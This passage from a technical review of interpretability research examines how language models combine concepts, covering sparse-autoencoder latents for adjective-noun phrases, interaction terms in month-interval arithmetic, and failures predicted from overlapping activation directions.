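A pre-activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, plus a constant. If the activation is a sum of contributions from the noun and the adjective, the pre-activation is too. The threshold can nevertheless make the active set behave quite differently. Take two latents with a threshold of 0.7 and, for simplicity, leave out the baseline:

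| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "shovel" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of "yellow" | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Pre-activation for "yellow shovel" | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| On for "shovel" alone | yes | no |
| On for "yellow" alone | no | no |
| On for "yellow shovel" | no | yes |

Latent A turns off when the adjective is added, although the vectors add exactly and the interaction term is zero. If "yellow" contributes a vector of length 2, a cosine of −0.2 with the direction the latent responds to is enough to produce its −0.4, without any special opposition between shovels and yellow. Latent B also results from plain addition, although it looks like a dedicated latent for yellow shovels because it is on only for the combination.

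In the example, latent A's pre-activation of 0.6 counts as near zero because it lies between −0.7 and 0.7, even though the adjective pushed it down. We therefore can't tell from the 80% figure whether a latent narrowly missed its threshold or its concept vanished from the activation. To separate these cases, we would need to know how strong each latent was before the adjective was added and how far it fell.

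The categories also mean different things for different autoencoders. Mistral seemed to be an exception because almost all of its lost latents that had been on earlier were negative. But its autoencoders use a plain ReLU, whose threshold is zero, so a latent that is off cannot have a positive pre-activation. Bolik and colleagues used 0.1 as the boundary for this model, and whether a pre-activation below −0.1 indicates real suppression depends on how large pre-activations usually are.

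The union claim fails by design for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents on, as Bolik and colleagues point out. Suppose the limit is 64 and "shovel" uses all 64 places. Each latent that "yellow" brings in must then displace one of the noun's. If the adjective brings in twenty, the lost-latent rate is 20/64, or 31%, even if the vectors add perfectly. The GPT-2 autoencoders in the study have such a limit, so their lost latents are not evidence against addition. The limit may also explain why most of these latents had pre-activations that were neither near zero nor negative, since a latent can be clearly positive and still be off because others are stronger. The Gemma autoencoders, which supply most of the evidence, have no fixed limit for an individual input.

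### Overlap, absorption and dictionary size

Bolik and colleagues tested whether overlapping directions could explain the losses, as they do in the example with latent A. They took the noun's activation and added a weighted mix of up to 2,000 randomly chosen latent directions, scaled to the same length as the activation. With positive weights, this turned off about as many latents as real adjectives did in some of Gemma's early and middle layers. But only the losses from real adjectives grew with depth. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, even negative and mixed weights turned off many latents. They rarely did so in Gemma, although real adjectives had similar effects in all four model families. The researchers conclude that overlap probably contributes but is unlikely to be the main cause.

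However, a mixture of random directions is a poor substitute for "yellow". A real adjective may add a few particular directions, and in later layers these may overlap with the noun's latents more than random directions do. The experiment is evidence against random overlap as the whole explanation, but it provides little evidence about overlap between related concepts.

Absorption is another possible explanation. A latent for a more specific kind of object might fire instead of the general one, as the latent for "short" fired instead of the one for "starts with S". The Gemma autoencoders are Matryoshka autoencoders, which must reconstruct activations reasonably well even with only the first part of their dictionary. This encourages general latents and reduces absorption. If absorption were the main cause, these autoencoders should behave differently from the others. The trends were similar,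 so Bolik and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete too.

That comparison is weak because all the Matryoshka autoencoders belong to Gemma models and all the others to different models, so we can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the model. Their fixed limit would also make the GPT-2 autoencoders lose latents even without absorption. A direct test would repeat Chanin and colleagues' ablation, removing the "shovel" direction from whichever latents are on for "yellow shovel" and checking whether the model still treats the object as a shovel.

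Gemma autoencoders also lost latents in much the same way whether they had 16,000 or 262,000 latents, and whether they were trained to keep more or fewer of them on. Research on images gives another reason to doubt that larger dictionaries would help. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) created pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. They matched each attribute to one or more latents, then checked whether the latents for "striped" turned on and those for "solid" turned off. Larger dictionaries matched the human labels better, but their latents could respond less reliably to the change. Medium-sized dictionaries offered the best compromise.

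Finally, Bolik and colleagues asked whether the lost latents were hard for people to interpret. A language model described each latent and used the description to predict where the latent would be active. The predictions tended to be slightly less accurate for lost latents than for surviving ones, but the difference was small compared with the variation within each group.

### Lost latents are not yet an interaction

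The model could retain almost everything about the shovel even when the lost-latent rate is high, because the rate counts every latent equally, however weak it was. Suppose ten latents are on at strength 10 and ninety at strength 1. Turning off forty of the weak ones gives a rate of 40%, but if the latents' directions are perpendicular, this removes less than 4% of the squared length of their sum.

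Another experiment in the study suggests that discarding activation strengths can lose useful information. Bolik and colleagues grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by similarity and compared the groups with human categories. For Llama, the highest agreement was 0.43 with whole activations and 0.30 with active sets alone, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For some Gemma autoencoders, however, the active sets did slightly better.

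Finding an interaction term requires examining the activations themselves. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with embedding models. It combined 25 adjectives for colour, material, size and shape with 25 nouns to make all 625 possible phrases, including "magenta watermelon". For the colours, it compared the embedding of a phrase such as "red ball" with several alternatives. In Google's and Mistral's models, the closest was "red-colored ball", followed by the sum of "red" and "ball". The sum was closer than either word alone or a full sentence with the same meaning, such as "color of ball is red". In OpenAI's model, the sum was not clearly closer than the sentences.

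Plain adjectives and nouns therefore seem to add fairly well in these embeddings, whereas a noun's active set inside a language model may lose half its latents. The two results are compatible, as latent A shows, but they come from different models and different kinds of vector. The embeddings represent whole phrases, while the active sets belong to a single position in the middle of a model. Cosine similarity is also only a rough guide to how much of the actual embedding the sum misses. For 8,956 compound words, such as "bookstore" and "hamstring", Nagar and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.85 between the sum and the actual embedding in both Google's and Mistral's models. At that value, about 27% of the actual vector's squared length lies outside the direction of the sum.

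Researchers could answer this question with Bolik and colleagues' sentences if every adjective appeared with every noun. They could then split the activation at the noun, as in the table of colours and shapes, and measure the interaction term and the lost latents on the same phrases.

### Adjectives that change the noun

Adding "yellow" to a noun leaves the noun's meaning intact, but adding "fake" or "former" does not. A fake gun isn't a gun, and a former president isn't president. If a model understands such phrases, some of the noun's latents should arguably turn off, so a perfect union of the adjective's and noun's latents would be a sign that the model has failed to understand the phrase.

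Linguists classify adjectives by how they affect the noun's meaning. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of adjective by using an embedding model to find the right paraphrase of a phrase among 4,000. They then trained the model further on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions and repeated the test. The last two columns show how often the right paraphrase ranked first.

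| Kind | Example | Meaning | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red car | a car, and red | 33.2% | 40.3% |
| Subsective | large ant | an ant, and large for an ant | 22.9% | 27.9% |
| Relational | electric car | a car that runs on electricity | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| Modal | alleged thief | possibly a thief | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| Privative | toy gun | not a gun | 6.5% | 7.0% |

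Privative adjectives were by far the hardest, and the extra training barely helped. Mohr and colleagues explain that the embeddings closest to "gun" mislead the search when a phrase such as "toy gun" denotes something that isn't a gun. The result shows that the model handles these phrases badly, but it doesn't show whether their embeddings differ from the sum of their words' embeddings, because a model that added "toy" and "gun" might well fail in the same way.

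Adding a vector for "fake" to a noun's vector works poorly because the adjective's effect depends on the noun. A fake gun doesn't shoot and a fake passport isn't valid, so no single vector can cancel the right property in both cases. One solution, which Nagar and colleagues trace to work by Baroni and Zamparelli in 2010, treats an adjective as a function that turns the noun's vector into the phrase's vector and can change each noun differently. Most research on combining adjective and noun vectors does not discuss privative adjectives such as "fake", according to *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025), although a 2013 study included "former" and "mock". A network could also keep "fake" and "gun" as separate contributions and work out the consequences in later layers, much as it can store binding labels and compare them only when a question requires it.

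One task in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tests whether language models can tell if a sentence still holds without its adjective. A runner who set a new record set a record, but police who arrested an alleged thief did not necessarily arrest a thief. Linear classifiers could predict the answer from the models' activations better than chance, but the models' own answers were much less consistent. The base version of LLaMA-2 7B scored 78 out of 100, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. Three different models scored exactly 78.49, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question, so even the high scores may mean little.

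The classifiers' success doesn't show that the adjective and noun interact. "Alleged" blocks the inference for almost any noun and "new" for hardly any, so a classifier could often succeed by recognising the adjective alone. Phrases whose answer depends on both words would be more informative. For example, an artificial reef can be a real reef, but an artificial flower isn't a real flower. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) reports that language models can generalise to new adjective-noun pairs, but that their answers don't match the full range of human judgements. The paper examines the models' answers rather than their activations.

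None of these studies compares the active sets for "gun" and "fake gun", or measures an interaction term for them. Bolik and colleagues' method would need only a new list of adjectives to test this case. If lost latents reflect changes in meaning, "fake gun" should lose more of the noun's latents than "black gun", and the lost latents should be for shooting and danger rather than for shape. If "black" turns off just as many of the same latents, the lost-latent rate is a poor measure of changes in meaning.

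## Months and intervals: an answer held in an interaction term

A model could represent a yellow shovel by adding "yellow" and "shovel", but some tasks rule addition out. In one prompt that Arora and colleagues used, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, and this is the same length of time as from May 13 to a date whose month is missing. The right continuation is "July". If A, B and C are the three months in the prompt, the model has to find the interval from A to B and count it on from C:

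$$D = C + (B - A) \pmod{12}$$

The months are numbered from 0 to 11, and "mod 12" means that the count starts again after December. The interval from October to January is three months, and the same interval from November gives the answer, February, since 10 + (0 − 9) = 1.

### Why a sum cannot hold the interval

Suppose the activation at the end of the prompt contains a code for the interval, meaning a vector that is the same for every pair of months two apart and different for pairs six apart. This code can't be a contribution from A plus a contribution from B. The table shows the interval when both months are either January or July:

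| | B = January | B = July |
|---|---|---|
| A = January | 0 | 6 |
| A = July | 6 | 0 |

If the contributions add, the two diagonals of the table have the same total, because each includes both contributions from A and both from B. Twice the code for an interval of 0 therefore equals twice the code for an interval of 6, so the two intervals have the same code.

The same reasoning covers all the other intervals. In an additive code, each extra month must change the code by the same vector. Twelve steps lead back to the start, so the vector must be zero. This problem arises because months form a cycle. On a number line, an additive code can represent the interval, since B − A is the sum of B and −A.

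A sum can contain A and B separately, so the model can compute the interval later. But an activation that represents the interval itself must include an interaction term for A and B.

The answer D depends on all three months jointly. If A and B stay fixed while C runs through the year, D also takes every value once, so its average code is the same for every A and B. The same is true if either of the other two pairs stays fixed. A code for D therefore contributes nothing to any term that involves only one or two months.

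### Eight terms and two measures

Arora and colleagues made prompts for all 1,728 combinations of three months and recorded the activation at the last token in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024. They repeated this with ten random variations of the person addressed, the word for the event and the day of the month. With three factors, the split into a mean, single-factor terms and interactions has eight terms:

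$$\varphi(A,B,C)=\mu+h_A+h_B+h_C+h_{AB}+h_{BC}+h_{CA}+h_{ABC}$$

The term $h_{AB}$ is the average activation over the twelve prompts with a given A and B, minus the mean and the separate terms for A and B. The three-way term $h_{ABC}$ is what remains after subtracting the mean and all the other terms. Each of the ten variations is decomposed separately, so differences in names and dates don't end up in $h_{ABC}$.

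The *mode fraction* measures how far an interaction term depends on the relation alone. For the A–B term, one can calculate it by averaging the twelve vectors that share an interval, such as those for January–March and February–April, and dividing the squared length of the average by the mean squared length of the vectors. If each vector consists of a shared part of length 3 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that cancels in the average, the mode fraction is 9/10.

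Arora and colleagues define the same quantity with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the table of vectors as a sum of waves. Each wave completes a whole number of cycles as A runs through the year, and a whole number as B does. Moving both months forward by one leaves the interval unchanged. A wave that depends only on the interval must therefore stay the same too, which requires its change with A to cancel its change with B. The mode fraction is the share of squared length in these waves:

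$$m(H_{AB})=\frac{\sum_{k_A=-k_B}\lVert\hat h_{k_Ak_B}\rVert^2}{\sum_{k_A,k_B}\lVert\hat h_{k_Ak_B}\rVert^2}$$

Here $H_{AB}$ is the set of all A–B vectors, and $\hat h_{k_Ak_B}$ is the wave component that completes $k_A$ cycles as A varies and $k_B$ cycles as B varies. Only 11 of the 121 possible waves meet the condition, so a random term would score about 0.09. For the three-way term, the measure counts waves that depend only on D, and a random term would score about 0.008.

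A term can be perfectly regular and still be tiny, so the *energy fraction* measures its size as the share of the variance it accounts for, such as the 7% for colours and shapes. A share is more informative than an absolute length because activations get much larger from layer to layer, mostly because their mean grows.

Repeated months distort both measures. At layer 15, in one of the ten variations, the A–B vectors averaged 7.4 in length when A and B were the same month and between 2.3 and 5.9 otherwise. Based on the squares of these averages, repeated months seem to account for about 30% of the size of the A–B term and more than half the size of the B–C and C–A terms. Arora and colleagues therefore excluded prompts with repeated months from their main results.

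### From the interval to the answer

On prompts with three different months, the model's first choice was correct 62.2% of the time. The right month was among its three most probable answers 85.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Arora and colleagues mostly used top-three accuracy because it depends less on the length of the interval.

To find out which terms the model uses, they ablated single interaction terms at the last token, one layer at a time. In a second experiment they kept only the mean and one interaction term at that position.

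| Term | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | Largest drop in accuracy at layers 15–17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then falls sharply |
| B–C | Little change at any layer | Accuracy falls sharply around layers 14–15 |
| C–A | Little change at any layer | Accuracy falls sharply around layers 14–15 |
| A–B–C | Sharp drop after layer 17 | No better than the mean alone before layer 17, better than the intact model afterwards |

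The two measures change at the same depth. From the early layers onwards, the A–B term depends mainly on the interval. It peaks at layer 15 and starts to shrink around layers 17 and 18. The three-way term has no clear structure until layer 17, then grows rapidly and comes to depend on D.

The model calculates its output from the last token's final activation, so a three-way term had to appear there eventually, but the model didn't have to store the interval there first. To test whether the second step needs the first, Arora and colleagues removed the A–B term at layer 15 and repeated the split in every later layer. The three-way term no longer grew sharply at layer 18. Its structure recovered slightly in later layers, but its size remained far below normal.

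The model can still answer when the last token's representation at layer 16 is reduced to the mean and the A–B term. Since that term contains no information about C, later layers must get C from its position in the prompt. They can't recover the interval as easily, because accuracy falls when the A–B term is removed from the last token at layer 16.

Keeping only the three-way term in later layers raised accuracy above the intact model's. Arora and colleagues suggest that the other terms interfere with the last steps of the calculation. For example, the single-month terms might favour certain months regardless of the question, although the experiments don't identify such a bias. The model couldn't make this correction itself, because computing the three-way term for one prompt requires the activations for all 1,728 prompts.

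### Neat structure that the model doesn't use

Before layer 17, the B–C and C–A terms also depend strongly on the interval between their two months, but removing either one hardly affects the answer. The C–A result is more informative because the model could have found the missing month as B + (C − A), by counting four months from January to May and adding four to March. It evidently relies on the interval from January to March instead.

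The unused terms are also smaller than the A–B term, so removing them disturbs the activation less, which makes the comparison less even. At layer 15, C–A vectors for different months had average lengths between 1.2 and 3.2, and B–C vectors between 0.9 and 1.9. Still, across models, keeping one of these terms together with the mean gave about the same accuracy as keeping the mean alone, so there is no sign that the model can use either to find the answer.

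If the model doesn't use this structure, the structure must have another source. One candidate is the link Karkada and colleagues found between how often two months co-occur and the interval between them. Given this link, any part of an activation that reflects how strongly two months are associated will also depend on their interval, whatever the task. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the link to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

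Arora and colleagues tested this explanation with prompts that mention three items but don't require the calculation:

- One prompt had the same wording as the original but used twelve fruits instead of months.
- One asked only for the month after C.
- One listed talks in three months and asked for the month of the second talk.

In both prompts with months, the pair terms were small but could still be highly regular. The three-way term stayed close to zero in all three prompts. Co-occurrence of months is therefore enough to produce pair terms that depend on the interval, but the three-way term requires the task.

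Co-occurrence probably also shapes the A–B term. In Karkada and colleagues' data, months co-occur less often the further apart they are, and the A–B vectors likewise get shorter with distance. Their average length is 5.9 for an interval of one month, falls to 2.3 for seven, and rises to 4.0 for eleven, which is equivalent to going back one month.

Co-occurrence can't supply the direction of the interval, because January and March co-occur equally often whichever comes first. It doesn't distinguish an interval of two months from one of ten, but the task requires this. A high mode fraction doesn't show that the interaction term encodes direction, since a term that depended only on distance would also score 1.

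A model can also represent single months in a regular geometry without using it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2, like Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, arranges the months and weekdays in circles, but that GPT-2 achieves only trivial accuracy on questions such as which month is four months after January.

### Changing the interval and borrowing it from a clock

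Steering can show whether the model uses the interval, including its direction. Arora and colleagues averaged the A–B vectors for each interval, which gives one vector $\bar h_\gamma$ for each interval $\gamma$. To lengthen the interval by $\delta$ months, they changed the activation to

$$\tilde\varphi=\varphi+\bar h_{\gamma+\delta}-\bar h_\gamma$$

In the conference example, the interval is two months. Replacing the vector for two months with the vector for six months should change the answer from July to November.

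They measured how much this raised the target month's score relative to its competitors. Steering with the interval vectors began to work at layers 14–15 and became less effective around layers 17–18. From layer 18 onwards, steering with vectors calculated in the same way for the answer D worked. The model therefore uses what distinguishes one interval from another, not just the presence of some A–B term.

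The steering vector depends on the current interval as well as the desired change, as it must on a cycle. It is still simple to calculate. Because the other terms cancel, the difference between the two averaged A–B vectors equals the difference between the average activation of all prompts with one interval and that of all prompts with the other.

If the A–B term represents an interval in general, it should also work outside the calendar. Arora and colleagues wrote similar prompts about clock times, with the numbers 1 to 12 in place of the months, and replaced each A–B vector in the month prompts with the corresponding vector from the clock prompts. This restored the accuracy lost by removing the month vectors. Steering also worked across the two kinds of prompt.

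The transfer worked better in one direction than the other. In the two Llama models, vectors from clock prompts raised accuracy on months above normal, while vectors from month prompts lowered accuracy on clock times below normal.

The three-way term transferred much less reliably. This makes sense if the term represents the answer, since "February" and "2 o'clock" require different outputs even when the intervals are the same. Arora and colleagues improved the transfer by rotating one set of vectors to match the other. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the prompt variations and tested it on the rest. However, a rotation can align any two sets of vectors with the same shape, so its success shows that the answers are arranged similarly in the two domains, but not that the model uses the same code for both.

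### When the prompt states the interval

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the same Llama model adds an interval stated in the prompt, as in "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than rotating August by half a turn around the circle of months.

To show this, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that carries the result in month questions and copied it into prompts such as "a+b=". The model then gave the ordinary sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February".

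The errors also fit ordinary addition. With intervals of up to 24 months, the model answered every question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when it was larger. Rotation around a circle would not explain why accuracy drops when the count passes December.

Most of the addition happens in 28 neurons at layer 18, which are 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately). For intervals of up to twelve months, turning off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 81% to 37%, while turning off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 78%.

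These neurons show how an interaction can arise. Each neuron calculates two weighted sums of the numbers in the activation, applies a non-linear function to one of them and multiplies the results. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting point and the other on the interval. Products are useful here because the neurons encode sums as positions on circles, and adding two angles requires multiplication:

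$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

The main circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 units, which suits decimal numbers, and none of them repeats every 12.

The timing matches that in the experiments with an unstated interval. Feucht and colleagues found that the stated interval reaches the last token at layer 15, and that the MLP at layer 18 combines it with the starting month. Arora and colleagues found that the model relies on the A–B term from layer 15 and on the three-way term from about layer 18.

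The codes at layer 18 are harder to reconcile. Feucht and colleagues could still distinguish a sum of 9 from a sum of 21 there, although both mean September. Arora and colleagues' three-way term, however, already depends on the final month at that layer. An ordinary sum could explain part of this dependence. Sums that mean the same month, such as 9 and 21, differ by a multiple of 12, so they are either both odd or both even and have the same position on the circle that repeats every two units.

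Arora and colleagues point out that the two findings involve the same layer, but they did not examine individual neurons, so it is unknown whether the same 28 neurons complete their task. Feucht and colleagues did not study questions about the distance between two months. There is therefore still no neuron-level explanation of how the model subtracts January from March.

### Other models and other cycles

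Arora and colleagues repeated their experiments on seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, using months, weekdays and the seven notes of the musical scale. They used clock times only for the Llama models, because the other models split numbers such as 12 into separate digits. The table shows how often the model ranked the right answer first and how often it ranked it in the top three. With seven possible answers, guessing would give 14% and 43%.

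| Model | Weekdays, first | Weekdays, first three | Notes, first | Notes, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.3% | 96.8% | 70.9% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.8% | 98.6% | 79.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 75.4% | 98.7% | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 67.5% | 94.0% | 84.9% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.4% | 98.8% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.5% | 98.3% | 75.1% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-small-24B | 79.5% | 95.7% | 76.7% | 99.1% |

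In every model and for every concept, the damage from removing the A–B term peaked in earlier layers than the damage from removing the three-way term, while removing the B–C or C–A term had little effect. The shift from the A–B term to the three-way term was usually abrupt, but in the Gemma models it extended over several layers.

Arora and colleagues gave all these models fixed templates, adjusted so that each model could answer with the next token. Every item had to have the same number of tokens. The results therefore describe prompts that the models handle fairly well, and the models might use other methods when the wording is freer. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on months fell from 81% to 19% when the question asked when a pregnant woman would give birth.

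The experiments also cover only the last token, so they don't show what the model calculates at earlier positions. Addition must fail in these tasks because each has a definite answer on a cycle, but for combinations such as "yellow shovel", the task doesn't require an interaction term. The number of prompts also grows quickly with more factors. Adding a fourth month would increase it from 1,728 to 20,736.

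## Overlapping directions and failed combinations

A model can also get a combination wrong when the activation contains no interaction term. Even if the activation is exactly the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, interference can distort the reading of each when the directions overlap.

Suppose the direction for "blue" is (1, 0) and the direction for "square" is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. If both concepts are present at strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). The simplest way to read a concept is to take the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction. This gives 1.6 for "blue" and 1.6 for "square", although both should be 1. A red square, which contains only "square" of these two concepts, gives 0.6 for "blue". If a later layer treats anything above 0.5 as blue, it will misclassify the red square as blue.

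A corrected readout can still recover the right answer from the activation. The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with "blue" and 0 with "square", while (0, 1.25) has a dot product of 0 with "blue" and 1 with "square". Each has a dot product of exactly 1 with the activation (1.6, 0.8). These readout vectors work like the unbinding vectors in Smolensky's tensor products.

The drawback is sensitivity to noise. Both corrected readouts have length 1.25, so random noise in the activation disturbs them 25% more than it disturbs a readout of length 1. For two directions with cosine *c*, the factor is

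$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}$$

When two directions almost coincide, the amount of each can be estimated only from the small difference between them, which a little noise can obscure. Compared with orthogonal directions, the same noise causes 3.2 times as much error in a least-squares estimate of each amount at a cosine of 0.95, and 7.1 times as much at 0.99.

As with the roles in a tensor product, linear readouts can't be exact for every concept when there are more directions than dimensions. A non-linear method can still succeed if few concepts are present at once. For example, if only one of three concepts in a plane is present, the activation lies along that concept's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore separates the claim that a model represents concepts linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them, which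 people often merge. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million concepts, a hundred of them present at once, where non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. These figures are rough because the formulas behind them leave out constant factors, but the 4,096 dimensions of a typical model lie between them.

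### Predicting failures from angles

If overlap causes errors, the angles between concepts should reveal in advance which combinations a model will get wrong. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this with a measure they call compositional interference:

$$\mathrm{CI}(C)=\max_{i\in S}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S,\,j\neq i}\lvert\cos(a_i,a_j)\rvert$$

*C* is the set of concepts in the combination, *S* is the set of directions that represent them, and $a_i$ is one of those directions. For each direction, one adds up its absolute cosines with all the others and divides by the number of directions, and the score is the largest result. "Blue" and "square" in the example score 0.6/2 = 0.3. Because the cosines are absolute, directions that point away from each other also count as overlapping, although they lower each other's readings instead of raising them.

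A corrected readout exists in principle, but Lu and colleagues argue that overlap still matters in practice because activations are noisy and later layers read them imperfectly. They prove that if every readout vector is slightly wrong, the upper limit on the error rises with the overlap between the concepts present. For two concepts of equal length, that limit rises by at most 41%, even if they point in the same direction. The theorem therefore gives more support for the claim that overlap increases error than for the size of the increase.

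Lu and colleagues estimate CI without running the model on the combined input. For a question about the birth year of the author of *1984*, they take one activation from a prompt about the author of *1984* and another from a prompt about George Orwell's birth year. Avoiding combined inputs matters because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of concepts.

Before calculating angles, Lu and colleagues centre the activations by sorting them into clusters of similar prompts and subtracting each cluster's mean. They do this because activations from similar prompts share a large component unrelated to the concepts. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but if their cluster's mean is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves two perpendicular vectors.

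The result depends on centring. On two-step questions, the correlation between CI and correct answers was −0.21 with centring and +0.18 without it. Within each pairing of clusters, higher CI went with more errors even before centring, but the pairings differed in typical angle and difficulty, which hid the trend when Lu and colleagues pooled them. This explanation is reasonable, but they had some freedom in the analysis because they identified the clusters for their main model by inspecting plots of its activations. For the additional models, they used an automatic clustering method.

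### Commands, two-step questions and facts in other languages

The most controlled test used SCAN, an artificial language that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. A network has to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained 24 transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on 4% to 80% of the distinct commands. Every model received 100,000 training examples, so only the variety of the examples changed, not their number. They estimated a word's direction by averaging the activations at that word over the training commands containing it.

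The models' accuracy on new commands ranged from 17% to 99.9%. The researchers based their conclusions on the 13 models between 20% and 99%, since the others failed or succeeded on almost every command. In all 13, commands with higher CI failed more often. The correlation between CI and correctness ranged from −0.04 to −0.28, so CI explained at most about 8% of the variance. The trend generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, although it was weaker for the shortest ones.

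The second test used 26 sets of two-step questions and three language models. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, so that a wrong answer reflected a failure to combine them. Llama-3.2-3B still got 78% of these questions wrong. The correlation was −0.21 for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B, and −0.15 for OLMo-7B.

For factual recall, the prompts were sentences such as "la capital de España es". Lu and colleagues took the direction for the fact from the English version of the prompt. The language needed a set of directions rather than one, which they extracted from ordinary Spanish text. They examined ten languages separately, using facts that the model could recall in English. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlations ranged from −0.08 in Chinese to −0.29 in Dutch.

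The table shows how well CI ranks combinations by their risk of failure. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of failures among the top-ranked combinations, averaged over successive cutoffs in the list. A random ranking gets a score equal to the failure rate.

| Test | Model | Random order | Ranked by CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 4% of commands | 12 dimensions | 0.30 | 0.46 |
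| SCAN, 8% of commands | 64 dimensions | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| SCAN, 16% of commands | 8 dimensions | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.24 | 0.23 |

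The ranking is better than chance almost everywhere, but it is far from reliable at predicting individual failures. In two further models, it beat a random order in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a large amount of Chinese text, may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese without having to combine anything.

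CI predicted accuracy less well for whole categories of facts, such as all national capitals. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was significant in only five of the ten languages, and in Vietnamese it was slightly positive.

### Whether the overlap causes the errors

Lu and colleagues did not directly change the angle between two concepts' directions to see whether accuracy changed too. Varying the training commands in SCAN altered the geometry, but it also gave the models more kinds of command to learn from, which could improve accuracy regardless of the angles. A direct test would push two directions apart, keep the training data fixed and check whether the model becomes better at combining those two concepts.

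The predictions use no activations from the combined input, so they also don't show that the combined activations were sums. The failures could come from an interaction term, or from a part that never reached the relevant position.

Lu and colleagues chose the layer using a development set of 10% of the examples, and it was typically in the middle of the model, for instance the 13th of 27 for two-step questions. Setting these examples aside protects against picking a layer that predicts well only by luck. It also creates a practical problem, because someone has to run some combined inputs and see which ones fail before the method can be tuned to predict the rest.

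Rarity in training is the most obvious alternative cause. A model that has rarely seen a fact may give it a poorly separated direction and also struggle to use it in a combination, without the angle causing the errors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that the frequency and importance of features affect how small networks arrange them. The networks often gave opposite directions to features that tend not to occur together. Excluding questions where the model gets a separate step wrong removes the facts it doesn't know, but not those it barely knows.

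Lu and colleagues could check this in SCAN because they had all the training data. In 11 of 13 models, CI correlated more strongly with correctness than did the frequency of the command's words or how often those words occurred together. Simple rarity is unlikely to explain the failures in SCAN anyway, since commands made of more common words failed slightly more often. This may be because common words tend to appear in longer commands.

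A second check used 75 models trained on identical data from different random starting points. Lu and colleagues predicted each model's failures with its own CI ranking and with the rankings of the other 74. When the 75 rankings were ordered from worst to best predictor, the model's own came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. The difference is statistically significant, so the geometry specific to each model carries some information. But another model's ranking predicted the failures better about 45% of the time, so much of what CI captures in SCAN may be shared by all models trained on the same commands. There is no comparable check for the language models, whose training data are mostly unavailable or too large to count.

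Overlap can be useful when concepts are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can then arrange the concepts' directions so that interference reinforces the signal. If most squares in the data are blue, evidence for "square" is also evidence for "blue", so the extra 0.6 in the reading of "blue" is usually right, but it is wrong for a red square. Correlations in the data can thus lead a network to an arrangement that suits common combinations but causes errors on unusual ones.

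Lu and colleagues mention this kind of reinforcement as a possible reason why, in OLMo and Qwen, accuracy did not rise steadily as CI fell among the 10% of two-step questions with the highest CI.

### Whether new combinations require perpendicular parts

Uselis and colleagues' theorem linking generalisation to perpendicular sums concerns what a linear classifier learns from an incomplete set of combinations. The red and blue shapes show how the right angles arise. If the red circle is at (0, 0), the blue circle at (1, 0), the red square at (0.6, 0.8) and the blue square at (1.6, 0.8), the activations are exact sums. Now suppose we train a classifier for "blue" without the red square.

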